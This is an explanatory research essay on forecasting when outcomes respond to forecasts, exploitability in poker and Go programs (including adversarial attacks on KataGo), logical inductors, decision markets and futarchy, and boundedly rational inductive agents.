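Defensive forecasters can stay calibrated even when outcomes respond to their forecasts, because their guarantees hold even against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. Perdomo uses this to turn the existence proofs of 1954 into an efficient method. A defensive forecaster makes forecasts for *n* rounds and observes the outcomes. For each new case, it picks one of those rounds at random and applies the forecasting rule it used in that round. With 100 tests that vary continuously with the forecast and a million rounds, the average error on every test is at most about 0.02, with 95% probability. This bound holds even if the chance of the event jumps as the forecast changes, as it does when a school gives extra help to every student whose predicted chance of graduating is below some cutoff.

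But Perdomo also shows that the resulting forecasts can be as inaccurate as possible. Suppose the chance of an event is always one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 0.50 or less, and one point below it otherwise. Then no single forecast can match the chance it produces. A forecaster who chooses at random between 0.50 and a number very slightly above it is right on average and passes every continuous test to within a tiny error, but has a Brier score of about 0.25. A forecaster who always announced 0 would make the chance 0.01 and score 0.01.

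A trader could buy shares from the second forecaster for nothing and gain an average of one cent each, without limit. An unexploitable reasoner would therefore have to keep raising its price until it reached about 0.50, where its Brier score is worst. The second forecaster's tiny, permanent error makes it exploitable but also allows it to be so accurate.

The outcomes alone would not reveal this because, as Perdomo points out, when forecasts pass all the tests, events look as though the forecaster were merely predicting them well. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives examples in which stable predictions are arbitrarily worse than optimal ones. *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) explains that stability concerns how well predictions fit the data they produced, whereas optimality depends on what would have happened under other predictions.

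Perdomo's results apply to what the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) calls outcome performativity. In such cases the forecast affects the outcome only through the prediction itself, and it does not change the information the forecaster started with. According to the survey, car navigation does not straightforwardly fit this description. In *Performative Risk Control*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) offer a related guarantee for models that people use to make decisions. Their method adjusts a model step by step and keeps a chosen measure of risk under control throughout, even though each version may change the outcomes.

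### Forecasts with conditions

Another approach is to forecast the outcome for each way people might respond. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) uses the example of a Covid-19 forecast. Suppose the government imposes social distancing if the forecast probability of many cases is above one half, and distancing always prevents a large outbreak. A high forecast then leads to few cases and a low one to many, so no forecast is correct. But the pair of forecasts "many cases without distancing, few cases with it" is correct whatever the government does. Boeken and colleagues prove that, when we know only which variables can influence which, we can be sure a correct conditional forecast exists if and only if the condition (here, distancing) accounts for the forecast's entire effect on the outcome.

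Even then, a forecaster may score better by lying. Suppose the true chance of many cases is 0.50 with distancing and 0.90 without it, and the government chooses whichever option has the lower forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the government chooses distancing, and the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.25. If the forecaster falsely announces 1.00 for distancing, the government does nothing, and the expected score improves to 0.09. Nobody finds out that the forecast for distancing was false, because the government did not try it.

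Boeken and colleagues propose, as one remedy, tying the forecaster's reward to how well things turn out for the decision maker. Another remedy is to estimate the forecaster's error separately from the unpredictability of the event. If we can observe two independent outcomes *y*₁ and *y*₂ under the same forecast, such as whether each of two similar banks has a run, the product (*p* − *y*₁)(*p* − *y*₂) averages (*p* − *r*)². A forecaster who minimizes this average has no reason to exaggerate. But the average is zero for all three self-fulfilling forecasts of the bank run, so minimizing it gives the forecaster no reason to prefer calm to panic.

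### What truth is there to track?

Truth-tracking does no better than non-exploitability at choosing between the three bank forecasts. If we measure how far each forecast is from the chance it produces, all three are perfect, and they are also the only forecasts at which a trader has no edge. If we use the Brier score instead, we reward forecasters for making events predictable, even if their forecasts are dishonest or the events are bad.

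The rule by which depositors respond to forecasts is still a truth that does not depend on which forecast is announced. Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, show that a forecaster can learn enough about how outcomes respond to identify good decisions for many different goals with a single predictor. But betting on announced forecasts does not force a reasoner to learn the depositors' rule. If it always announces 0.95, no bet on what would have happened after a forecast of 0.05 can settle. The reasoner may keep predicting runs correctly without learning that it could have predicted calm just as correctly. If it knows the rule, it can see that either forecast would come true, and it needs some view of whether bank runs are bad to choose between them.

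## What do poker and Go programs show about playing to be unexploitable?

A player can be unexploitable in a two-player game without knowing anything about the opponent. But a player who beats strong opponents may still be very exploitable. Poker programs are nearly unexploitable in one form of poker, while Go programs that outplay every human have lost most of their games against opponents trained to find their weaknesses.

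### A guarantee without a model

A two-player game is zero-sum if one player always wins exactly what the other loses. In rock-paper-scissors for $1 a round, someone who picks each throw at random a third of the time breaks even on average against any opponent, even one who knows the strategy. Against an opponent who always picks rock, this player still only breaks even on average, whereas always picking paper would win $1 a round. But always picking paper loses $1 a round if the opponent switches to scissors.

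When both players pick at random like this, they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither can gain by changing only their own strategy. All equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game give a player the same average payoff, called the value of the game. An equilibrium strategy guarantees at least this value on average. If the opponent had a strategy that held the player below it, the opponent could gain by switching to that strategy, so the players would not have been in equilibrium.

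The exploitability of a strategy is how much a best-responding opponent wins beyond the value of the game. If someone plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each, the best response is to play paper every round, which wins 40% of rounds and loses 30%. At a dollar a round, the exploitability is 10 cents a round. In many games one seat has an advantage, so Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, let the opponent play each seat half the time. If a best-responding opponent wins *a* in the first seat and *b* in the second, the exploitability is (*a* + *b*)/2.

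### Learning from regret

Counterfactual regret minimization, the method behind many of the strongest poker programs, looks for an equilibrium by having a program play against itself. The regret for an action is how much more the player would have earned so far by always choosing it. Suppose the program plays scissors against rock and loses $1. Rock would have tied and paper would have won $1, so the regrets are $1 for rock and $2 for paper. In the next round, the program is twice as likely to pick paper as rock. In poker, it keeps a separate regret for every action at every decision point. This takes far less memory than keeping one for every complete strategy, because even a toy poker game with six cards and 288 decision points has more than 10⁸⁶ complete strategies that involve no random choices.

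The program's strategies may keep changing, but their average approaches an equilibrium. Suppose the first player has averaged *u* dollars a round, and neither player's average regret exceeds ε. Then no fixed strategy would have earned more than *u* + ε against the second player's average strategy, or more than −*u* + ε against the first player's. These two limits average ε, so the exploitability of the average strategies is at most ε.

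In *Heads-up Limit Hold’em Poker is Solved* (2015), Bowling, Burch and colleagues used a faster version of this method on a form of poker with two players and fixed bet sizes. Their program, Cepheus, needed 900 core-years of computation, which took 68.5 days on a cluster of computers. Its exploitability was 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand. If the big blind were $1, a perfect opponent would gain about a tenth of a cent per hand.

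Bowling and colleagues called the game "essentially" solved because a lifetime of play would be too short to detect such a small loss reliably. Someone who played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would play about 61 million hands. Luck changes the result of one hand by about 5 big blinds, so even over 61 million hands the average could easily be off by a thousandth of a big blind. Bowling and colleagues also proved that the dealer's advantage is between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

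### Strong programs with large weaknesses

In no-limit poker, players can bet any amount up to all their chips, and the two-player game has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. Programs in the 2010s therefore solved a simplified game that treated similar hands as identical and allowed only a few bet sizes. They then translated the solution back to the real game.

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested no-limit poker programs against a simple opponent called local best response. This opponent can look up what the program would do with any hand, so after each bet it uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each of the 1,326 hands the program could hold. It then picks the action that would earn the most if neither player bet again. Because it follows the rules of poker, a perfect opponent would win at least as much, so the winnings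 of local best response are a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

Each competition program tested lost at least 3,180 thousandths of a big blind per hand to this opponent, local best response. A program that folded every hand would be far less exploitable, losing only 750, the average of the two forced bets. But it would lose that much to every opponent, while matches between the top three programs in the 2016 competition were all decided by less than 24. Head-to-head results can also reverse the ranking by exploitability. Act1 lost less to local best response than Slumbot did, but Slumbot had beaten Act1 in the competition.

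Another program in the study distinguished every possible hand but considered only four actions: folding, calling, betting the size of the pot and betting everything. An opponent limited to the same actions could win at most 90 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Local best response lost 536 thousandths per hand under this restriction, which shows that a lower bound on exploitability can be very uninformative. It won 2,403 when it could choose from 56 bets. The program was nearly safe from opponents limited to its four actions but very exploitable by a larger class, as a reasoner's prices can be.

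### Measuring exploitability in newer work

Rudolph and colleagues made it possible to calculate exploitability exactly, in under two minutes, for five games with millions of decision points. Four are versions of tic-tac-toe and the board game Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves, and the fifth is a dice game with bluffing. They used the games to test policy gradient methods, which gradually shift a strategy towards actions that earn more.

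Many researchers had expected such methods to fail in games with hidden information. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, two players who keep adjusting to each other may cycle through rock, paper and scissors forever. But modern versions of these methods also reward random play and limit how much the strategy changes at each step. In 7,000 training runs, methods based on older game-solving algorithms, including counterfactual regret minimization, did not produce less exploitable strategies than these simpler ones.

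Rudolph and colleagues warn that four of their games are rather similar, that they tested only one version of each older approach, and that longer training might change the results. The simpler approach has some theoretical support. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) gave the first proof that a policy gradient method gets close to an equilibrium of a slightly modified game at some point during self-play, though not necessarily at the end.

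In these five games, the methods that were harder to exploit also tended to win head to head. So when researchers compare similar programs on small games, winning can be a useful sign that a program is hard to exploit. It is a much less reliable sign in larger games, where nobody can calculate exploitability.

### Superhuman and exploitable

Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so researchers can only set a lower bound on a program's exploitability by searching for opponents that beat it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained such an opponent against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary had access to KataGo's response to any position, but KataGo could not learn from its losses. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

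The adversary won all 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo played without looking ahead. When KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move, which makes it much stronger than any human, the adversary won 97.3% of games. Even when KataGo examined ten million, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer, the adversary won 72% of 50 games. Yet human amateurs, who lose to KataGo, beat the adversary, so the three form a cycle as in rock-paper-scissors.

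The adversary wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. At those odds, a bettor who recognized the trick could pay a cent for a bet on KataGo's defeat and usually collect a dollar. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from game records and used it to win more than 90% of games against a KataGo program online.

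KataGo's developer responded by adding such positions to its training. The original adversary then lost all 50 games against a newer version that examined 32 positions per move. But after more training, the adversary won 47% of games against that version, even when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others. The table shows how often new adversaries won.

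| Defence | Type of attack | Positions examined per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 version | Tricking KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Same version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 version | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Same defence, separately trained adversary | Ring | 512 | 81% |
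| A different type of neural network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. The separately trained adversary, for example, won only 4% of games when the program examined 4,096 positions. But the adversary had needed less than 5% as much computation as the defended program. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation. The new ring attacks were similar enough for humans to handle them all in much the same way, but the programs did not learn a general defence.

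In the repeated rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the defence, so searches that need less computation might help. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method called MADRID that, without training an opponent, looks for situations in which a program plays badly.

Tseng and colleagues also suggest letting a program keep learning as its adversaries learn. This would make it more like a logical inductor, but a Go program can train only against attacks that somebody has already found.

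### Six players

With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees its user the equilibrium payoff. Brown and Sandholm (2019) illustrate one reason with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a place on a ring and wants to be far from the others. With three players, stands at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock form an equilibrium, and so do stands at 1, 5 and 9. If one player picks 4 from the first arrangement and another picks 5 from the second, they end up next to each other, although both chose an equilibrium strategy. In a two-player zero-sum game, players can choose strategies from different equilibria and the combination is still an equilibrium.

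Brown and Sandholm therefore built Pluribus, a program for six-player no-limit poker, to beat strong humans rather than to reach an equilibrium. It learned its basic strategy by regret minimization in eight days on one 64-core server, then improved it by searching during play. According to Carnegie Mellon University, Pluribus came out ahead over 10,000 hands against 13 leading professionals, who played five at a time. In a separate test, professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of the program. These results are good evidence that Pluribus plays well against people, but they don't establish an upper limit on how much a group of opponents who had studied it could win from it.

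### Safety and profit

Pluribus does not adapt to its opponents' mistakes, which makes it harder to trick but means it wins less money from weak players than it could. Rock-paper-scissors has the same trade-off. Suppose a player betting $1 a round picks paper on 10% of rounds and plays at random on the rest. The player earns an average of 10 cents a round against someone who always picks rock, but loses 10 cents a round to someone who always picks scissors. Increasing the share of rounds reserved for paper raises the profit against the first opponent and the loss to the second by the same amount.

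In some repeated games, a player can avoid this trade-off. In *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) studied which departures from equilibrium are safe, meaning that they still guarantee the value of the game on average. Suppose rock-paper-scissors had a fourth option, "pass", which costs whoever picks it $1 whatever the other player does. If an opponent passes, the player gains a dollar and can risk it by picking paper in the next round. At worst, the player breaks even over the two rounds.

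Ordinary rock-paper-scissors offers no such gifts, because every throw breaks even against random play. Winning a dollar by luck doesn't make it safe to stop playing randomly. If a player threw randomly in the first round and switched to paper only after a win, an opponent who knew this could pick scissors in the second. The player would then end up at zero after a first-round win or tie and a dollar down after a loss, for an average loss of 33 cents.

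These methods usually require knowing an equilibrium strategy in advance. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in a later paper also called *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, point out that this is feasible in small games but not in no-limit poker, where programs can only approximate an equilibrium. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) proposes a weaker standard, "adaptation safety", under which trying to profit from an opponent's weaknesses must not make a player more exploitable. This seems sensible for players who are already exploitable, but it protects them only from new weaknesses.

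### Games and beliefs

A defensive forecaster is much like a poker player who follows an equilibrium strategy. Its game against the gambler is also zero-sum, and its guarantee holds without a model of the events.

But unexploitable beliefs have to reflect patterns that unexploitable play can ignore. Someone who plays rock-paper-scissors at random against an opponent who always picks rock misses a chance to profit, but loses nothing on average. By contrast, a reasoner who kept pricing "the next throw will be rock" at 33 cents would be exploitable, so it has to learn that the opponent always picks rock.

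Guarding against the worst case also makes less sense when nobody is trying to cause it. Suppose a farmer can plant a field with a crop that earns $100 in wet years and nothing in dry ones, or with another that does the reverse. Planting half the field with each guarantees $50. If nine years in ten are wet, planting only the first crop earns $90 on average. The weather can't respond to the farmer's choice, as an opponent could, so there is less reason to give up an average of $40 a year for the guarantee.

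Most of life is not zero-sum either. Suppose two neighbours would each gain $10 if they both helped to dig a well, but a neighbour who dug alone would lose $1. Refusing to dig guarantees $0, while digging risks a loss, so a player who wants the best guarantee will never dig, even if the other neighbour is willing to. Learning agents may discover that they gain more by cooperating, but they have to consider what other agents are likely to do, which the worst-case guarantee was meant to make unnecessary.

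## Why do unexploitable beliefs not settle what to do?

To choose well, an agent has to estimate what would happen under each of its options, including those it will reject. Bets on what would happen under the rejected options never settle, so an agent can have unexploitable beliefs and still reject the best option forever.

The usual rule is to take the action with the highest expected reward. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern defended expected utility in 1944 with an argument that Garrabrant and colleagues compare to the Dutch book argument. Combining this rule with a logical inductor's estimates seems natural.

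### Five dollars or ten

Suppose an agent that cares only about money can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill each day. Demski and Garrabrant call this the five-and-ten problem. The agent uses a logical inductor to estimate its expected reward from taking each bill, then takes the bill with the higher estimate.

In 2017 Scott Garrabrant showed that this agent may end up always taking the $5. Suppose the agent estimates that it will get $5 if it takes the $5 and $0 if it takes the $10. It takes the $5 and receives the amount it expected, so it never tests its absurd estimate for the $10.

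To correct that estimate, a trader needs a bet that counts only if the agent takes the 10, which it can build from ordinary shares. If the inductor's probability for B given A is *p*, the trader buys one share in "A and B" and sells *p* shares in A, which together cost nothing. If A is true, the trader has in effect bought B for *p* dollars, and if A is false, neither kind of share pays and the bet is void. Here A is "the agent takes the 10", but the agent takes the 5, so the bet is void and the trader gains nothing.

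A rich trader could do better by buying until the estimate for the 10 rose above $5, because the agent would then take the 10 and the bets would pay. Garrabrant's construction prevents this by giving most of the money to a single trader who holds the estimates at $5 and $0. This trader's bets about the 5 are correct and its bets about the 10 are void, so it never loses money and can do the same the next day. The other traders are too poor to move the estimate far enough. The market still meets the logical induction criterion, so the criterion permits this failure but does not make it inevitable.

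A tiny error in prices can make a conditional probability badly wrong. Suppose the inductor prices "the agent takes the 10" at 0.001 and "the agent takes the 10 and gets $10" at 0. These prices should be equal, and they differ by only a tenth of a cent. But the conditional probability is their ratio, which is 0 when it should be 1. The theorems about logical inductors guarantee that the difference between the prices shrinks to zero. Both prices also shrink to zero, though, so the ratio can stay wrong.

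One repair is to make the prices agree exactly, rather than approximately, with everything already proven. This works here because a short proof shows that taking the 10 pays $10. The repair doesn't help an agent that has to learn from experience what its actions pay.

An agent that is certain that it will take the 5 has a further problem, because the ratio is then zero divided by zero. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the agent can't solve this by learning or thinking more. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes the same difficulty in choosing between policies. If a program will follow one policy, supposing that it follows another contradicts logical facts, and it is unclear which laws of logic to suspend when working out the consequences.

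### Exploration

The obvious remedy is to have the agent try each action occasionally. In Garrabrant's version, the agent takes the 5 whenever the inductor's price for "the agent takes the 5" falls below 1%, and likewise for the 10. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher estimated payoff. The inductor can't predict exactly when the agent will explore, as with the sentence about its own price. The agent learns to take the 10 on about 99% of days, and taking the 5 on the rest costs it an average of 5 cents a day.

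An agent could lose less to exploration by exploring less and less often. If it explores on day *n* with probability 1/*n*, starting on day 2, it will explore about 13 times in the first million days. It never stops, so a trader who corrects the estimate can profit without limit, although the share of days spent exploring tends to zero. If the probability is 1/*n*² instead, there is an even chance that the agent never explores, and it almost certainly explores only finitely often. The trader's profit is then limited, and the criterion no longer requires the inductor to learn. Feedback is unlimited only if the probabilities add up to infinity.

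Even then, learning may be extremely slow. If an agent explores on day *n* with probability 1/*n*, the expected number of explorations does not reach 100 until after day 10⁴³. Some actions are also too dangerous to try even once. If the random choices are independent and their probabilities add up to infinity, the agent will sooner or later take an action that destroys it.

An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from exploration, because an action may have different results when the agent takes it at random. Suppose the agent receives the bill it takes, plus a bonus of $100 times the inductor's price that day for "the agent takes the 5". This resembles Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor rewards people it expects to turn down a smaller sum. An agent that takes the 5 on 99% of days gets a bonus of about $99 and averages about $104 a day. One that takes the 10 on 99% of days gets a bonus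 of about $1 and averages about $11 a day.

Exploration leads the agent to the $11. The inductor's price doesn't depend on whether the agent will explore that day, so on exploration days taking the 10 adds $5 and leaves the bonus unchanged. The agent concludes that the 10 is better and starts taking it deliberately. The inductor learns to predict this, and the bonus disappears. Some decision theorists would still defend taking the 10, since the price is already fixed when the agent acts. But an agent that could choose its habits in advance would choose to take the 5.

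The same thing can happen between two agents. Suppose each can pay $1 to give the other $3, and the second tries to do whatever it predicts the first will do. If both pay, each gains $2. When the first refuses at random, the second does not predict this and pays anyway, so the first gains $3. The first therefore learns to refuse, the second learns to predict this and refuses too, and both end up with nothing.

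### Facts an agent would do better to ignore

Garrabrant's second obstacle arises even when a predictor knows exactly when the agent will explore. Suppose the agent has computed whether a distant digit of pi is even or odd, but a reliable predictor of its behaviour has not and thinks each is equally likely. The agent again takes a $5 or a $10 bill. It also gets $100 if the digit is odd and the predictor expects that it would have taken the $5 bill had the digit been even. The table shows the rewards from two policies, with averages over many such digits.

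| Policy | Digit even | Digit odd | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the 10 | $10 | $10 | $10.00 |
| Take the 5 if even and the 10 if odd | $5 | $110 | $57.50 |

The second policy is much better, but an agent that chooses after computing the digit won't follow it. If the digit is even, taking the 5 costs $5 and earns no bonus. If it is odd, the agent can no longer affect what it would have done with an even digit, so it takes the 10 either way. It would do better by choosing a policy before computing the digit and keeping to it.

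The example is artificial, but Garrabrant notes that people face similar choices when they keep secrets. A spokesperson who says "no comment" only when there is something to hide gives the secret away. The spokesperson must sometimes refuse to answer when there is nothing to hide, which achieves nothing on that occasion but protects future secrets.

Updateless decision theory deals with such cases by choosing the policy that looks best under the probabilities the agent had before it learned anything. A logical inductor has no suitable prior to return to. It could use its prices from an earlier day, but those reflect less computation about everything, not just about the digit. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* suggested that a better understanding of logical uncertainty might help explain updateless reasoning. Logical induction appeared a year later, but it did not solve this problem.

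### Decision markets

Organizations that use betting markets to make decisions face the first obstacle too. A decision market takes bets on what will happen under each option and cancels the bets on every option the organization does not choose. The economist Robin Hanson recalls in *My Best Idea* (2026) that he first proposed such markets in 1996. He calls government by decision markets futarchy.

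In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a manager who wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives developer A a 60% chance and developer B an 80% chance. An expert believes the chances are 70% and 80%. If she honestly raises A to 70%, the manager hires B, and she earns nothing because the bets on A are void. If she also pushes B below 70%, the manager hires A, and she can expect a reward for improving A's forecast. As with the false forecast for social distancing, nobody will find out that she lied about B.

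In 2010 Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that if the decision maker always picks the option that looks best, no scoring rule makes honest reporting the best strategy for every expert in such a market. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites their work as a reason to think that making real decisions by market is hard.

Chen and colleagues proved that a scoring rule can make the honest forecast an expert's only best one if and only if every option always has some chance of being chosen. If an option has no chance, two experts who disagree only about that option expect the same score from any given forecast, so no scoring rule can make each of them strictly prefer her own. If every option has some chance, the market can divide each expert's score by the chance that the manager's chosen option had of being picked. An option with a 1% chance then counts a hundred times as much when the manager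 picks it, so the expert's expected score is the same as if the manager tested every option.

This is exploration with larger bets, and it has similar drawbacks. If the manager could owe at most $1,000 for forecasts about an option, that maximum rises to $100,000 when the option has a 1% chance of being chosen. The manager must also be willing to hire the worse developer sometimes. Chen and colleagues admit that this is not credible, because managers prefer faster developers.

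### The futarchy debate

In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), the blogger Dynomight objected that a conditional price estimates what will be true if an organization chooses an option, which may differ from what the choice would cause. Suppose coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Traders bet on both coins, and the one with the higher price at the close is flipped. Bets on that coin pay $1 if it lands heads, and bets on the other are refunded. Traders should pay more for B, even though A is more likely to land heads, because if somebody discovers before the close that B always lands tails, its price will collapse and its buyers will get their money back.

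In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that such prices are biased but thinks organizations can avoid the problem. It arises only when new information comes out after traders set prices but before the decision is made. When Bolton Bailey tried the coin example with actual traders, they bid B far above A. But he revealed B's nature a day before the market closed, so the final prices were right.

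Dynomight then proposed a version in which the bias can last until the market closes. Every day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes and an equal chance that somebody reveals B's nature. In 200 such markets, about 100 close first. All of these flip B, and 59 get heads. In the other 100, B turns out to be the always-heads coin 59 times, and the market flips it only in those cases. Bets on B stand 159 times and win 118 times, so B is worth about 74 cents. Even if A landed heads 70% of the time, a market that closed early would flip B, which has only a 59% chance of heads.

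In response, Hanson proposes making waiting an option. Just before each possible decision, traders would bet on flipping A now, flipping B now, or waiting. No information could come out after the price is set and before the flip, so B would be worth 59 cents. He also recommends letting insiders trade and announcing decisions shortly before making them.

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that a market can create the bias by itself. Suppose a city's income will be 100 in good times and 60 in bad times, and building a bronze bull would reduce it by 1 either way. If traders believe the market would approve the bull only in good times, they expect an income of 99 with approval and 60 with rejection. So the market approves the bull, even though building it only lowers the city's income.

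According to the essay, the effect weakens when traders already know the state of the economy. But even then, small bets that correct the estimate for rejection are void as long as the market keeps approving the bull. A reader replying to Dynomight suggests that a market might escape this if someone rich enough buys an underpriced option until it wins, because then the bets stand. The reader adds that a richer manipulator might prevent this without ever losing money to better-informed traders. Garrabrant's rich trader keeps the agent from taking the 10 in the same way.

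Whether occasional random decisions would help depends on which bets stand. If all bets on the chosen option stand, *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* calculates that randomizing 5% of decisions removes only 5% of the link between approval and good times. If only bets on random decisions stand, the prices should reflect what each option causes, but the essay objects that this design is open to manipulation. If 1% of decisions are random and officials otherwise follow the higher price 80% of the time, a contractor could risk up to about 158 times the value of a contract on false bets and still expect to profit, because half of the random decisions go the other way, leaving its money at risk only 0.5% of the time. Honest traders would rarely collect either, although they could use the same money in many such markets at once.

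There is little evidence on how serious these problems are in practice. In the mid-2000s, Ford ran internal markets on whether customers would like certain car features if the company tested them. Features that traded at low and middling prices did worse than those prices implied. The essay suggests that traders took the decision to test a feature as a sign that it was good. But it calls this evidence circumstantial, and Ford may have cancelled some of the bets.

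Larger trials have begun only in the last few years. In *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom*, the cryptocurrency investment firm Galaxy reported in October 2026 that decision markets governed $50.5 million across 22 DAOs, online organizations that run on shared software. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes how people can raise the price of their own proposals without creating comparable value, and concludes that such markets still need human reviewers.

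### Indifference to stakes

Even an agent that gets feedback on every option may fail when the stakes are highest. A share pays $1 if its sentence is true, whether the sentence is about lunch or a war, and the logical induction criterion does not weight errors by their consequences.

Suppose an agent makes one decision a day and gets it wrong only on days 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. After a million days it has made seven mistakes, and its error rate is still falling towards zero. But if it had to decide on day 10,000 whether to shut down a failing reactor, it got that decision wrong, and the low error rate does not make up for the mistake.

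Larger bets when more is at stake would help only with important decisions that recur. A trader who foresaw the mistake on day 10,000 would earn more, but the profit from a single decision is still limited, so it would not count as exploitation. Any standard that tests an agent only in the long run has this weakness, including the one Oesterheld and colleagues apply directly to choices.

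## Can the standard be applied to choices directly?

Researchers can test an agent's choices for something like non-exploitability without asking what it believes about the options it rejects. In their theory of boundedly rational inductive agents, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) evaluate an agent by the rewards it receives and by how it treats advice that promises higher rewards. The theory does not define rewards for options the agent did not take, such as the bill it leaves behind in the five-and-ten problem.

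### Promises and tests

The agent makes decisions in an endless series of rounds. In each round, it chooses one of a finite set of options, estimates the reward it will get, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It has access to hypotheses, which are programs that output a recommended option and a promised reward in each round. The hypotheses might include every program that runs within a fixed multiple of *t*² steps in round *t*.

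The first requirement is that the agent must not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run. An agent that chooses badly can still meet this requirement by making low estimates.

Under the second requirement, coverage, the agent rejects a hypothesis in every round where the hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate. To justify rejecting a hypothesis infinitely often, the agent must have a test set, which is a set of rounds in which it chose what the hypothesis recommended. The hypothesis's record, the sum of rewards minus promises over those tests, must fall without limit. For example, a hypothesis that promises 0.90 and delivers 0.60 in each test has a record of −30 after 100 tests.

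A boundedly rational inductive agent meets both requirements for every hypothesis in the class. If a hypothesis reliably delivers the reward it promises, coverage requires the agent's estimates to be at least that high. Because the agent may not overestimate, its actual rewards must reach that level too.

Comparing hypotheses by their average rewards, without promises, would not work. Suppose each option is a number and the reward is the number chosen. One hypothesis picks the largest number, and another picks the smallest number above 0.5. If the agent tests the first only when the options are 0.2 and 0.4, and the second only when they are 0.6 and 0.9, their average rewards are 0.4 and 0.6, so the worse hypothesis looks better. With promises, the first hypothesis can promise exactly the reward it will deliver in each round. It never breaks a promise, whichever rounds the agent uses for tests,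 so the agent cannot keep rejecting it.

### An auction for control

Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by auctioning each decision. Each hypothesis starts with an account balance of zero. It bids the reward it promises, or its whole balance if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the winning bid as its own estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and collects the reward.

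Each hypothesis also receives an allowance that shrinks over time. In one of the paper's examples, hypothesis *i* receives 1/(*n* × *i*²) in round *n*, starting once *n* is greater than *i*. Suppose hypothesis 1 has $1, promises 90 cents and wins, but the reward is only 20 cents. It is left with 30 cents, so it can't outbid a rival that reliably promises and delivers 50 cents until its allowances add up to 20 cents. That takes about 220 rounds if the loss happens in round 1,000, and about 220,000 if it happens in round one million.

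The accounts show why the agent doesn't overestimate. Money enters them only as rewards and allowances, and leaves only as winning bids, which are the agent's estimates. Since no balance falls below zero, the winning bids can exceed the rewards in total by at most the total allowance. In the example, the allowance totals about $21 over the first million rounds.

The accounts also ensure coverage. The agent rejects a hypothesis only when the hypothesis has too little money to bid the full amount it promises, so its balance must be below $1. Since its allowances add up to infinity, its balance can be that low infinitely often only if it has lost an unlimited amount in tests.

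However, learning may be extremely slow. Suppose hypothesis number 1 always delivers 50 cents, while number 10 could deliver 90. With the allowances above, number 10 can't save the 50 cents it needs for a competitive bid until after round 10²². If the allowances shrank like 1/√*n* instead of 1/*n*, number 10 would need only about 800 rounds, but the limit on overestimation after a million rounds would rise from about 0.00002 to 0.003 per round.

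The auction needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses, by a factor that can grow as slowly as one likes. This is a great improvement on a logical inductor's exhaustive search for prices. But the agent can't run within the same time limit as the hypotheses it covers. If it did, some hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would reject this hypothesis whenever its own estimate was below 1, yet could never test it. (The proof assumes that infinitely many rounds have at least two options and an estimate below 1.)

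### A digit of pi and an adversarial offer

Suppose that in round *t* the agent chooses between a sure amount *x* and the value of binary digit number 2ᵗ of pi, which is 0 or 1. Let *x* alternate between 0.30 and 0.70, and suppose the agent cannot predict the digits better than chance. It should take the digit when *x* is 0.30 and the sure amount when *x* is 0.70, for an average of 0.60 per round.

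The two requirements force the agent to learn this. One hypothesis always recommends the sure amount and promises *x*. It keeps every promise, so from some round on the agent's estimates must be at least *x*. The agent's rewards must then average at least 0.50, but it could achieve this by always taking the sure amount. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. Half of the tested digits are 1s, so this hypothesis's record rises by an average of 0.01 per test, and the agent can't keep rejecting it either. Similar hypotheses that promise amounts even closer to 0.50 push the estimates up to 0.50 whenever *x* is 0.30. The estimates must therefore average at least 0.60, and the agent can earn that much only by choosing correctly in nearly every round.

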